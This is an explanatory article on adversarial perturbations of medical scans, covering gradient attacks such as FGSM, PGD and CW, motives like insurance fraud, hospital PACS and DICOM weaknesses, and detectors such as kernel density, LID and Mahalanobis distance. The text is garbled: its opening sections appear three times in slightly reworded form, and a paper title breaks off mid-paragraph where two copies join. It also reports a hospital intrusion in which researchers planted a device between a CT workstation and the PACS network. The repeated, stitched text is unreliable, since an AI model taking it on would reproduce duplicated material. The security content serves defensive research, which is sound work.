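# Detecting adversarial scans versus diagnosing them correctly in medical imaging

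## Perturbed scans and the two defences against them

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a deliberate change to a scan, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have carried out such attacks on models that read chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and of skin lesions, and microscope images of tissue. The two main defences are detectors and robust classifiers. A detector scores how suspicious a scan looks, and the system withholds its automated diagnosis if the score is too high. A robust classifier is a diagnostic model built to give the right diagnosis despite the change. Surveys list the two together, although only the robust classifier is meant to give the patient an automated diagnosis from an altered scan.

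Here, a scan is "perturbed" if someone has altered it to mislead the model, and "clean" otherwise.

### How a small change flips a diagnosis

An image classifier receives a scan as a grid of brightness values and processes them through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable parameters. The last layer produces one raw score for each possible diagnosis. A function called softmax then turns the scores into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a chest X-ray scores 2 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and 0 for "no finding", softmax gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the model's diagnosis is pneumothorax.

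Developers set the parameters by running labelled scans through the model and computing a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true diagnosis shrinks. The gradient of the loss shows which way to nudge each parameter to bring the loss down. An attacker does the same calculation with the parameters held fixed and the pixels free to move, and goes uphill. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

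$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the clean scan, x′ the perturbed one, y the true diagnosis, f the model and 𝓛 the loss. The expression on the right is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε caps it.

A change nobody can see can be enough to change the model's answer, mostly because a scan has so many pixels. Suppose the lead of the pneumothorax score over the other score were a weighted sum of the pixels, and one unit of brightness in any pixel shifted that lead by 0.002, up for some pixels and down for others. With a budget of 0.02, one pixel can shift the lead by only 0.00004. But an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and if the attacker pushes every one in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to about 2.6. The lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 0.6, and the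 probability of pneumothorax falls from 88% to about 35%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the lead by 0.01. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite such near-linear behaviour as one of the leading explanations in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) perturbed chest X-rays, then shuffled the same perturbation values at random across the pixels as a control. They scored the diagnostic models by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random scan with the disease above a random scan without it. The average AUC was 0.75 on clean scans, between 0.55 and 0.57 on perturbed scans, depending on the attack, and 0.75 on scans with the shuffled perturbations.

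Three attacks serve as the standard tests:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the budget after each one.
- CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, works on the raw scores and drives the true diagnosis below its nearest rival.

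All three are old by the standards of the field, but Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) still compared their new attack with them in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*.

A result about any of these attacks means little without its ε. If the budget is too small, the attack is feeble and the model looks sturdier than it is; if it is too large, a person can see the damage. Bortsova and colleagues settled on 0.02, with brightness running from −1 to 1, so that no pixel moved by more than one hundredth of the full range. Even then they could just make out the change in chest X-rays when they put the two versions next to each other, while in retinal and tissue images they could hardly see it at all. (The judges were the paper's own first authors, looking at a subset of the images.)

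A pixel budget is also only a proxy for whether the scan still shows the same thing. Pal and colleagues dropped the budget and used an image generator to redraw the X-ray until the classifier failed. Clinicians gave the same reading as before for 95.9% of the redrawn images when the task was to spot one disease, but for only 73.8% when it covered many. For the remaining quarter or so of the multi-disease images, it is hard to say that the model was wrong to change its answer. Robustness figures measured within a pixel budget do not carry over to attacks like this one.

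Some tampering changes the medical content of a scan. In *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a generative network added lung cancers to CT scans or removed them, and three radiologists who had not been warned diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour. A robust classifier does not help against this, because a correct reading of the altered image gives the wrong diagnosis for the patient. The two defences compared here address small perturbations that leave the anatomy in the scan unchanged.

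### Who might alter a scan, and from where

The motive that gets the most attention is money. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could get surgery approved by perturbing photographs of borderline lesions, and a reviewer would struggle to prove fraud because specialists disagree about such cases. An insurer required to cover eye surgery after a positive reading could perturb mildly positive scans to reduce its payouts, and the company behind a drug trial could make tumours appear to respond. Submitting someone else's scan could be exposed by a check against the patient's earlier images, because retinas, chests and skin are nearly as individual as fingerprints. Perturbing the patient's own scan avoids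 this problem because it leaves the identifying features in place.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, add that an attacker may want to do harm, for instance by making a model miss a lesion, or to get priority, as when a patient makes a fracture look slightly worse to be treated sooner. I would not give these motives equal weight. A small perturbation misleads the model but not a human reader, so it can hurt a patient only where the clinic acts on the model's output before, or without, a person reading the scan.

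## Perturbed scans and the two defences against them

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a deliberate change to a scan, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have carried out such attacks on models that read chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and of skin lesions, and microscope images of tissue. The two main defences are detectors and robust classifiers. A detector scores how suspicious a scan looks, and the system withholds its automated diagnosis when the score is too high. A robust classifier is a diagnostic model built to give the right answer despite the change. Surveys list the two side by side, but a patient whose scan is flagged by a detector gets no automated diagnosis, whereas a robust classifier that works still gives a correct one.

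Here, a scan is "perturbed" if someone has altered it to mislead the model, and "clean" otherwise.

### How a small change flips a diagnosis

An image classifier receives a scan as a grid of brightness values and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, which depend on millions of adjustable parameters. The last layer produces one raw score for each possible diagnosis. A function called softmax turns these scores into class probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a chest X-ray scores 2 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and 0 for "no finding", softmax gives 88% and 12%, and the model reports a pneumothorax.

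Developers set the parameters by running labelled scans through the model and computing a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true diagnosis shrinks. The gradient of the loss shows which way to nudge each parameter to bring the loss down. An attacker does the same calculation with the parameters fixed and the pixels free to move, and goes uphill. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

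$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the clean scan, x′ the perturbed one, y the true diagnosis, f the model and 𝓛 the loss. The expression on the right is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε limits it.

A change nobody can see can flip the diagnosis mostly because a scan has so many pixels. Suppose the lead of the pneumothorax score over the other score were a weighted sum of the pixels, and one unit of brightness in any pixel shifted that lead by 0.002, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. With a budget of 0.02, changing one pixel can shift the lead by only 0.00004. But an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and if the attacker changes every one in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to about 2.6. The lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 0.6, and the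 probability of pneumothorax falls from 88% to about 35%. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the lead by only 0.01, because most of it cancels out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists near-linear behaviour of this sort among the explanations researchers have put forward.

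In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues perturbed chest X-rays and, as a control, randomly shuffled the same perturbation values across the pixels. They scored the diagnostic models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with the disease above a random scan without it. The average AUC was 0.75 on clean scans. The perturbations cut it to 0.55 or 0.57, depending on the attack, while the shuffled versions left it at 0.75.

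Three attacks serve as the standard tests:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and after each one pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the budget.
- CW, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, works on the raw scores and drives the true diagnosis below its nearest rival.

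All three are old by the standards of the field, but Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) still compared their new attack with them in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*.

A result about any of these attacks means little without its ε. If the budget is too small, the attack is feeble and the model looks sturdier than it is; if it is too large, a person can see the damage. Bortsova and colleagues settled on 0.02, with brightness running from −1 to 1, so that no pixel moved by more than one hundredth of the full range. Even then they could just make out the change in chest X-rays when they put the two versions next to each other, while in retinal and tissue images they could hardly see it at all. (The judges were the paper's own first authors, looking at a subset of the images.)

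A pixel budget is also only a proxy for whether the scan still shows the same thing. Pal and colleagues set no such budget and used an image generator to redraw the X-ray until the classifier failed. Clinicians read 95.9% of the redrawn images the same way as the originals when the task was to detect one disease, but only 73.8% when it covered many. For the other 26.2% in the many-disease task, it is hard to say that the model was wrong to change its answer. Robustness figures measured within a pixel budget do not apply to attacks like this one.

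The two defences compared here address small perturbations that leave the visible anatomy unchanged. Tampering that changes the medical content is even further outside their scope. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used a generative network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour. A robust classifier doesn't help in such cases, because a correct reading of the altered image gives the wrong diagnosis for the patient.

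### Who might alter a scan, and from where

The motive that gets the most attention is money. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the need for it. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb photographs of borderline lesions, where specialists already disagree and a reviewer would struggle to prove anything. An insurer that had to cover eye surgery after a positive reading could also perturb mildly positive scans to avoid paying. Submitting somebody else's scan would be riskier because retinas, chests and skin are often as individual as fingerprints. A check against the patient's earlier images could expose a swap, whereas a perturbation leaves the identifying features in place.

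*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) adds two motives: to do harm, for instance by making a model miss a lesion, and to jump the queue, where a patient makes a fracture look slightly worse. Harm is less straightforward, because a small perturbation misleads the model but not a human reader. The perturbation endangers a patient mainly where the clinic acts on the model's output before a person reads the scan, or where nobody reads it. Such uses exist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first imaging model that diagnoses without a clinician's input.

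A fraudster who submits the scan can alter it without breaking into anything. Any other attacker has to reach the file between the scanner and the model. In most hospitals, it travels through the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and delivers scans. The workstation that controls the scanner sends each image in DICOM format to a central server, where radiologists retrieve it. An intruder on that server can reach every scan, while one on a radiologist's workstation can reach only the scans that pass through it.

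Mirsky and colleagues tested the route in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission. They walked in at night when the cleaners opened the doors and hid a small computer under a floor panel, between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. The installation took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and could read the images in transit, including on a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

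Some systems are also exposed to the internet. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM was designed when hospital networks were separate from the internet, and that it relies on the network being trustworthy. HIPAA Journal reports that the firm's TrendAI team found 3,627 DICOM servers, in more than 100 countries, that anyone could reach directly. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that many such services lack basic security controls, but they caution that these services are difficult to measure accurately, so the count is best treated as approximate.

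### What the attacker knows

Besides access to the scan, an attacker needs some knowledge of the model, because computing the perturbation requires a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. Levy and colleagues think this is realistic for medical products, since an attacker can buy one and extract the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and usually computes the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer to the target. Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box setting the most realistic.

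Finlayson and colleagues report results for a model that distinguishes pneumothorax from "no finding" on chest X-rays. It classified 94.9% of clean scans correctly, but none under a white-box PGD attack with ε = 0.02. When the perturbations came from a separately trained model of the same architecture, it classified 15.1% correctly.

That last figure probably flatters the attacker, who had the right architecture to work with. Bortsova and colleagues varied the conditions. When both chest X-ray models had started from the same general-purpose photographic training, transferred perturbations cut the average AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 if the architectures matched and to 0.50 if they differed. With matching architectures, training the substitute on different patients' images weakened the attack substantially. So secrecy about data and design buys some protection, though perhaps less as hospitals come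 to rely on shared components. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*

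## Perturbed scans and the two defences against them

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a deliberate change to a scan, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have attacked models that read chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and of skin lesions, and microscope images of tissue. There are two main defences. A detector scores how suspicious a scan looks, and the system withholds its automated diagnosis when the score is too high. A robust classifier is a diagnostic model built to give the right answer despite the change. Surveys list the two side by side, but a patient whose scan has been altered gets no automated diagnosis if the detector works and a correct one if the robust classifier works.

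Here, a perturbed scan is one that someone has altered to mislead the model, and any other scan is clean.

### How a small change flips a diagnosis

An image classifier receives a scan as a grid of brightness values and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable parameters. The last layer produces one raw score for each possible diagnosis. A function called softmax turns these scores into class probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a chest X-ray scores 2 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and 0 for "no finding", softmax gives 88% and 12%, and the model reports a pneumothorax.

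Developers set the parameters by running labelled scans through the model and computing a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true diagnosis shrinks. The gradient of the loss shows which way to nudge each parameter to bring the loss down. An attacker does the same calculation with the parameters fixed and the pixels free to move, and goes uphill. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

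$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the clean scan, x′ the perturbed one, y the true diagnosis, f the model and 𝓛 the loss. The perturbation budget ε caps the expression on the right, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

A change too small to see can change the model's output mostly because a scan has so many pixels. Suppose the pneumothorax score's lead over the other score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, and brightening any pixel by one unit shifted that lead by 0.002, up for some pixels and down for others. With a budget of 0.02, one pixel can shift the lead by only 0.00004. But a 256 by 256 X-ray has 65,536 pixels, and if the attacker pushes every one in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to about 2.6. The lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 0.6, and the probability of pneumothorax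 falls from 88% to about 35%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the lead by 0.01. Real networks are not weighted sums, but *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists near-linear behaviour of this sort among the explanations researchers have proposed.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) perturbed chest X-rays, then shuffled the same perturbation values at random across the pixels as a control. They scored the diagnostic models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with the disease above a random scan without it. The average AUC was 0.75 on clean scans, 0.55 or 0.57 on perturbed scans, depending on the attack, and 0.75 on scans with the shuffled perturbations.

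Three attacks serve as the standard tests:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that kind and after each one pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the budget.
- CW, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, works on the raw scores and drives the true diagnosis below its nearest rival.

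All three are old by the field's standards, but *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) still compared its new attack with them.

A result about any of these attacks means little without its ε. If the budget is too small, the attack is feeble and the model looks sturdier than it is; if it is too large, a person can see the damage. Bortsova and colleagues settled on 0.02, with brightness running from −1 to 1, so that no pixel moved by more than one hundredth of the full range. Even then they could just make out the change in chest X-rays when they put the two versions next to each other, while in retinal and tissue images they could hardly see it at all. (The judges were the paper's own first authors, looking at a subset of the images.)

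A pixel budget is also only an approximate way to ensure that the scan still shows the same thing. Pal and colleagues dropped the budget and had an image generator redraw the X-ray until the classifier failed. Clinicians read 95.9% of the redrawn images the same way as the originals when the task was to spot one disease, but only 73.8% when it covered many. For the remaining quarter of images in the multi-disease task, it is hard to say the model was wrong to change its answer. Robustness figures measured within a pixel budget do not carry over to attacks like this one.

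Both defences discussed here are meant for small perturbations that leave the visible anatomy unchanged, not for tampering that changes the medical content. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour. A robust classifier doesn't help against such tampering, because a correct reading of the altered image gives the wrong diagnosis for the patient.

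### Who might alter a scan, and from where

Money is the most discussed motive. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the need for it. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb photographs of borderline lesions, on which specialists already disagree, so a reviewer would struggle to prove wrongdoing. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery after a positive reading could also perturb mildly positive scans to cut its bills. Perturbing a patient's own scan leaves the identifying features in place, whereas a check against the patient's earlier images could expose a scan swapped in from somebody else, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints.

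*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) adds two motives. An attacker may want to harm a patient, for instance by making a model miss a lesion, or a patient may make a fracture look slightly worse to jump the queue. Causing harm is harder than it sounds, because a small perturbation misleads the model without changing what a human reader sees. It therefore endangers a patient mainly where the clinic acts on the model's output before a person reads the scan, or where nobody reads it. Such uses exist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first imaging model that diagnoses without a clinician's input.

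A fraudster who submits the scan can alter it without breaking into any system. Any other attacker has to reach the file on its way from the scanner to the model, and in most hospitals that route runs through the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and delivers scans. The workstation that controls the scanner sends each image to a central server in DICOM format, and radiologists fetch it from there. An intruder who gets into the server can reach every scan, but a single radiologist's workstation gives access only to the scans that pass through it.

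Mirsky and colleagues tested the route in a working hospital, with its permission. They walked in at night when the cleaners opened the doors and hid a small computer under a floor panel, between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. The installation took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and could read the images in transit, even on a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

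Some systems are also exposed to the internet. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM dates from a time when hospital networks were separate from the internet, and its design assumes the network can be trusted. HIPAA Journal reports that the firm's TrendAI team found 3,627 DICOM servers, in more than 100 countries, that anyone could reach directly. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many such services lack basic security controls, but notes that measuring them accurately is complicated, so the count is best treated as approximate.

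### What the attacker knows

Besides the scan, an attacker needs some knowledge of the model to obtain a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. Levy and colleagues think this is realistic for medical products, since an attacker can buy one and extract the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and usually computes the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer to the target model. Bortsova and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting.

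In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, a model that distinguishes pneumothorax from "no finding" on chest X-rays was right on 94.9% of clean scans. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a white-box PGD attack with ε = 0.02, and to 15.1% when the perturbations came from a separately trained model of the same architecture.

That last figure probably overstates how well an attacker would do, because this one had the right architecture. Bortsova and colleagues found that when the substitute and target chest X-ray models had started from the same training on everyday photographs, transferred perturbations cut the average AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 if the architectures matched and to 0.50 if they differed. With matching architectures, training the substitute on different patients' images also weakened the attack substantially. Keeping data and design secret therefore gives some protection, but it is less clear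 how long that will last, as *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) points out that open-source architectures make black-box attacks easier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, used a single tissue-image model to compute one fixed noise pattern, then added it unchanged to images for other models. One of those models fell from 92.75% accuracy to 46.89%. However, the pattern was clearly visible on some of the outside images.

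An attacker may also know about the defence and design the perturbation to get past it, which makes the attack an adaptive one.

There is no serious doubt that the models are vulnerable, at least on research datasets, or that at least one hospital's network is weak. But none of these works reports a case in which somebody perturbed a real patient's scan to mislead a model in clinical use. Finlayson and colleagues label their fraud scenarios hypothetical. Eight years later, *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a hospital where intruders plant 47 synthetic images in the PACS, but adds that the story is not evidence that this has ever happened. The motives are plausible but conjectural, and nobody can yet sensibly estimate how often a clinic should expect a perturbed scan.

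### What each defence returns

The two defences differ in their outputs. A system with a detector either diagnoses a scan or rejects it, which means giving no automated diagnosis and sending the scan elsewhere, such as to a radiologist. A robust classifier always returns a diagnosis, and its developers aim for the correct one on every version of the scan within the budget. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe detection as separating altered inputs from legitimate ones without attempting "robust inference", whereas adversarial training, the best-known way to make a robust classifier, aims at correct predictions on both clean and perturbed scans.

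| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean scan** | The system works as intended | An ordinary error, with no attacker involved | A false rejection: the clinic loses a usable automated result |
| **Perturbed scan** | The attack fails and the patient has a diagnosis | The attack succeeds | The detector succeeds, and the patient has no automated diagnosis |

Researchers score detectors on the last column. The detection rate is the share of perturbed scans that the detector rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean scans that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold, the suspicion score above which the system rejects a scan, and lowering it increases both rates. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the detector's AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other over all thresholds. It equals the chance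 that a random perturbed scan gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation. Ma and colleagues report AUCs of more than 98% for simple detectors on medical images. Bortsova's group used the same statistic to measure diagnosis, but a detector's AUC doesn't measure whether the diagnoses were correct.

The usual measure for robust classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of scans that the model still diagnoses correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A stronger attack that was not tried could lower the figure, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst attack the budget allows.

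The table does not separate out perturbed scans that fail to fool the model, such as the 15.1% in the black-box test above. A perfect detector rejects these scans too, even though the model would have diagnosed them correctly.

Suppose somebody has perturbed, within the budget, the chest X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax. The undefended model reports "no finding", and its confidence doesn't reveal the error. In the white-box test by Finlayson and colleagues, average confidence on chest X-rays rose from 96.1% on clean scans to 100% on perturbed ones. If the clinic uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, this patient's X-ray goes towards the back of the queue.

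A detector in front of the model rejects a scan when its suspicion score passes a threshold. If a perturbed scan shows a collapsed lung, rejecting it raises the detection rate but leaves the patient undiagnosed. A radiologist should still be able to see the collapse, because the perturbation leaves the anatomy unchanged, but someone has to read the scan soon. If the attacker wanted to delay the diagnosis, the rejection may have helped them do it.

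A robust classifier that withstands the perturbation in this scan reports the pneumothorax immediately, and the patient gets the same result as from an unaltered scan. But it doesn't flag the tampering, so the hospital does not learn that an intruder can alter its scans.

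## Building a detector that flags suspect scans

To build a detector, a developer has to choose something to measure about each scan, find out what values it takes on clean scans (and perhaps on perturbed ones), and turn the measurement into a single suspicion score.

Some detectors measure the pixels. Many others use the diagnostic model's features, which are the numbers its inner layers compute. A perturbation barely changes the pixels, but it has to change the features near the end of the network, or the diagnosis would stay the same. These features are also far fewer than the pixel values. In the models that Ma and colleagues attacked, a scan is represented by 150,528 numbers at the input and 128 at the second-last layer.

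### Comparing a scan with clean ones

Kernel density measures how crowded a scan's surroundings are. It assumes that clean scans with the same diagnosis have similar features and so lie close together, while perturbed scans land in sparser regions:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here z(x) is the list of features for scan x, and X_k is the set of training scans with diagnosis k, the one the model has just given x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training scan stops counting as its distance from x grows. (Ma and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since the density would then rise with distance.)

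Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training scans. If they lie at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 from a new scan, the new scan's density is 0.56. If the distances are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.2, its density is 0.04. A low density means a high suspicion score. If an attacker has made the model classify a collapsed lung as "no finding", the detector compares the altered X-ray with clean "no finding" X-rays. It works if the altered X-ray does not lie close to them.

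Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, uses the relative distances to a scan's nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r. On a flat sheet it grows with r², and in m dimensions with rᵐ. In many dimensions, therefore, most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. LID works backwards from the distances to an estimate of m:

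$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The formula takes n neighbours, and r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 8.5. Doubling every distance would leave both results unchanged, so LID measures the relative spacing of neighbours, which kernel density does not.

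The detector relies on perturbed scans tending to have higher LIDs than clean ones. Developers compute one LID for each layer of the network and combine them into a score using logistic regression, a simple classifier. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System Based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original LID detector was trained on clean, perturbed and merely noisy images, with the noisy ones labelled as harmless. This should make it less likely to flag a scan just because it is grainy.

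A cheaper approach is to summarise the clean scans instead of keeping them all for comparison. The developer fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the features of the clean scans with each diagnosis. This requires their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new scan is from the nearest mean, relative to the usual variation:

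$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{\big(z(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}\big(z(x)-\mu_k\big)}$$

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 on clean scans and another, unrelated feature has one of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 from the mean gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.25 in the first feature and 5 in the second, so the second shift is much more suspicious. Ordinary distance treats the two shifts as equal. Alkhowaiter and colleagues report that the method's inventors found the Mahalanobis distance significantly better than ordinary distance at detecting perturbed images.

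For a single diagnosis, ranking scans by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian. A detector can therefore use the probability density directly, as Li, Pan and Zhu did with a mixture of Gaussians.

### Learning from examples of attacks

A developer can also attack their own model, collect the perturbed scans and train a second network to tell them from clean ones. Dong and colleagues write the training objective as:

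$$\min_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\omega(x+\delta),\,1\big) + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\omega(x),\,0\big)\Big]$$

The detector f_ω, with parameters ω, should output 1 for a scan with a perturbation δ and 0 for the clean original. 𝓛_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and 𝔼 is the average over the training scans. The developer chooses β, the weight given to mistakes on clean scans. A larger β discourages false rejections but usually leads to more missed attacks.

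A detector fitted only to clean scans can be built without guessing which attack will come. However, it may also flag scans that show a rare disease or come from a new scanner, because these also differ from the scans it was fitted to. A detector trained on both attacked and clean scans can learn to ignore such differences if its clean examples include them, but it may miss attacks that leave traces unlike those in its training data.

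Many detectors combine comparisons between scans with training on attacks. Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance all describe a scan by comparing it with others, but the published versions often pass those measurements to a logistic regression trained on perturbed examples. Anyone who wants a detector that can be built without attack examples should check how it computes its final score, as well as what it measures.

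Dong and colleagues describe a detector that uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the diagnosis. Attacks shift the usual distribution of these values. Another detector checks for disagreement between the internal blocks of a vision transformer, a type of image network. A third works on segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours. It breaks the image into frequencies and measures the error in reconstructing them.

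Alkhowaiter and colleagues check the main network's answers against a second model, a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Their system rejects an image if the network's answer is not among the forest's 22 most likely answers. They tested it on everyday photographs with 100 possible labels. The method seems hard to transfer to a model with only two diagnoses. If the forest listed both, the list would always include the network's answer, and the system would never reject a scan. If it listed only one, the system would reject every scan on which the models disagreed, even if no one had tampered with it.

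### Are attacks on medical images easy to detect?

Ma and colleagues concluded that they are. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrained it separately for three tasks:

- to recognise moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs;
- to distinguish pneumothorax from "no finding" in chest X-rays;
- to distinguish malignant from benign lesions in dermoscopy images, which are close-up photographs of the skin.

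The training sets contained 75,397, 53,219 and 18,438 images respectively.

The models correctly classified 91.0% of clean retinal test images, 94.0% of clean chest X-rays and 87.6% of clean skin images. The group then attacked them with FGSM, PGD, CW and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but always starts from the clean image. With a perturbation limit of only 1/255, the three iterative attacks cut accuracy to below 0.5% on every task, while the single-step FGSM cut it to about 1% on retinal images, 2% on chest X-rays and 30% on skin images. The chest X-ray model's AUC on clean scans was only 61%, so it was weaker than its 94.0% accuracy suggests. High accuracy with a low AUC is typical of a dataset in which one answer is much more common than the other.

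The paper argues that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, where attacks often need a perturbation budget above 8/255. But that figure comes from attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any error. The paper attributes the vulnerability of medical models mainly to using networks that are too large for the task, which makes the loss rise steeply around each scan.

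To test detection, Ma's group perturbed only images that the models had diagnosed correctly. They fitted four detectors on one part of the held-out images and tested them on the rest. The first used kernel density and the second used LID, each with a logistic regression. The third was a random forest trained on the second-last layer's features, and the fourth used a different classifier on rounded (quantised) versions of those features. The table gives each detector's AUC in per cent.

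| Images | Attack | Kernel density | LID | Features | Quantised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retina** | FGSM | 100.00 | 94.20 | 99.97 | 98.87 |
| | BIM | 100.00 | 99.63 | 100.00 | 99.82 |
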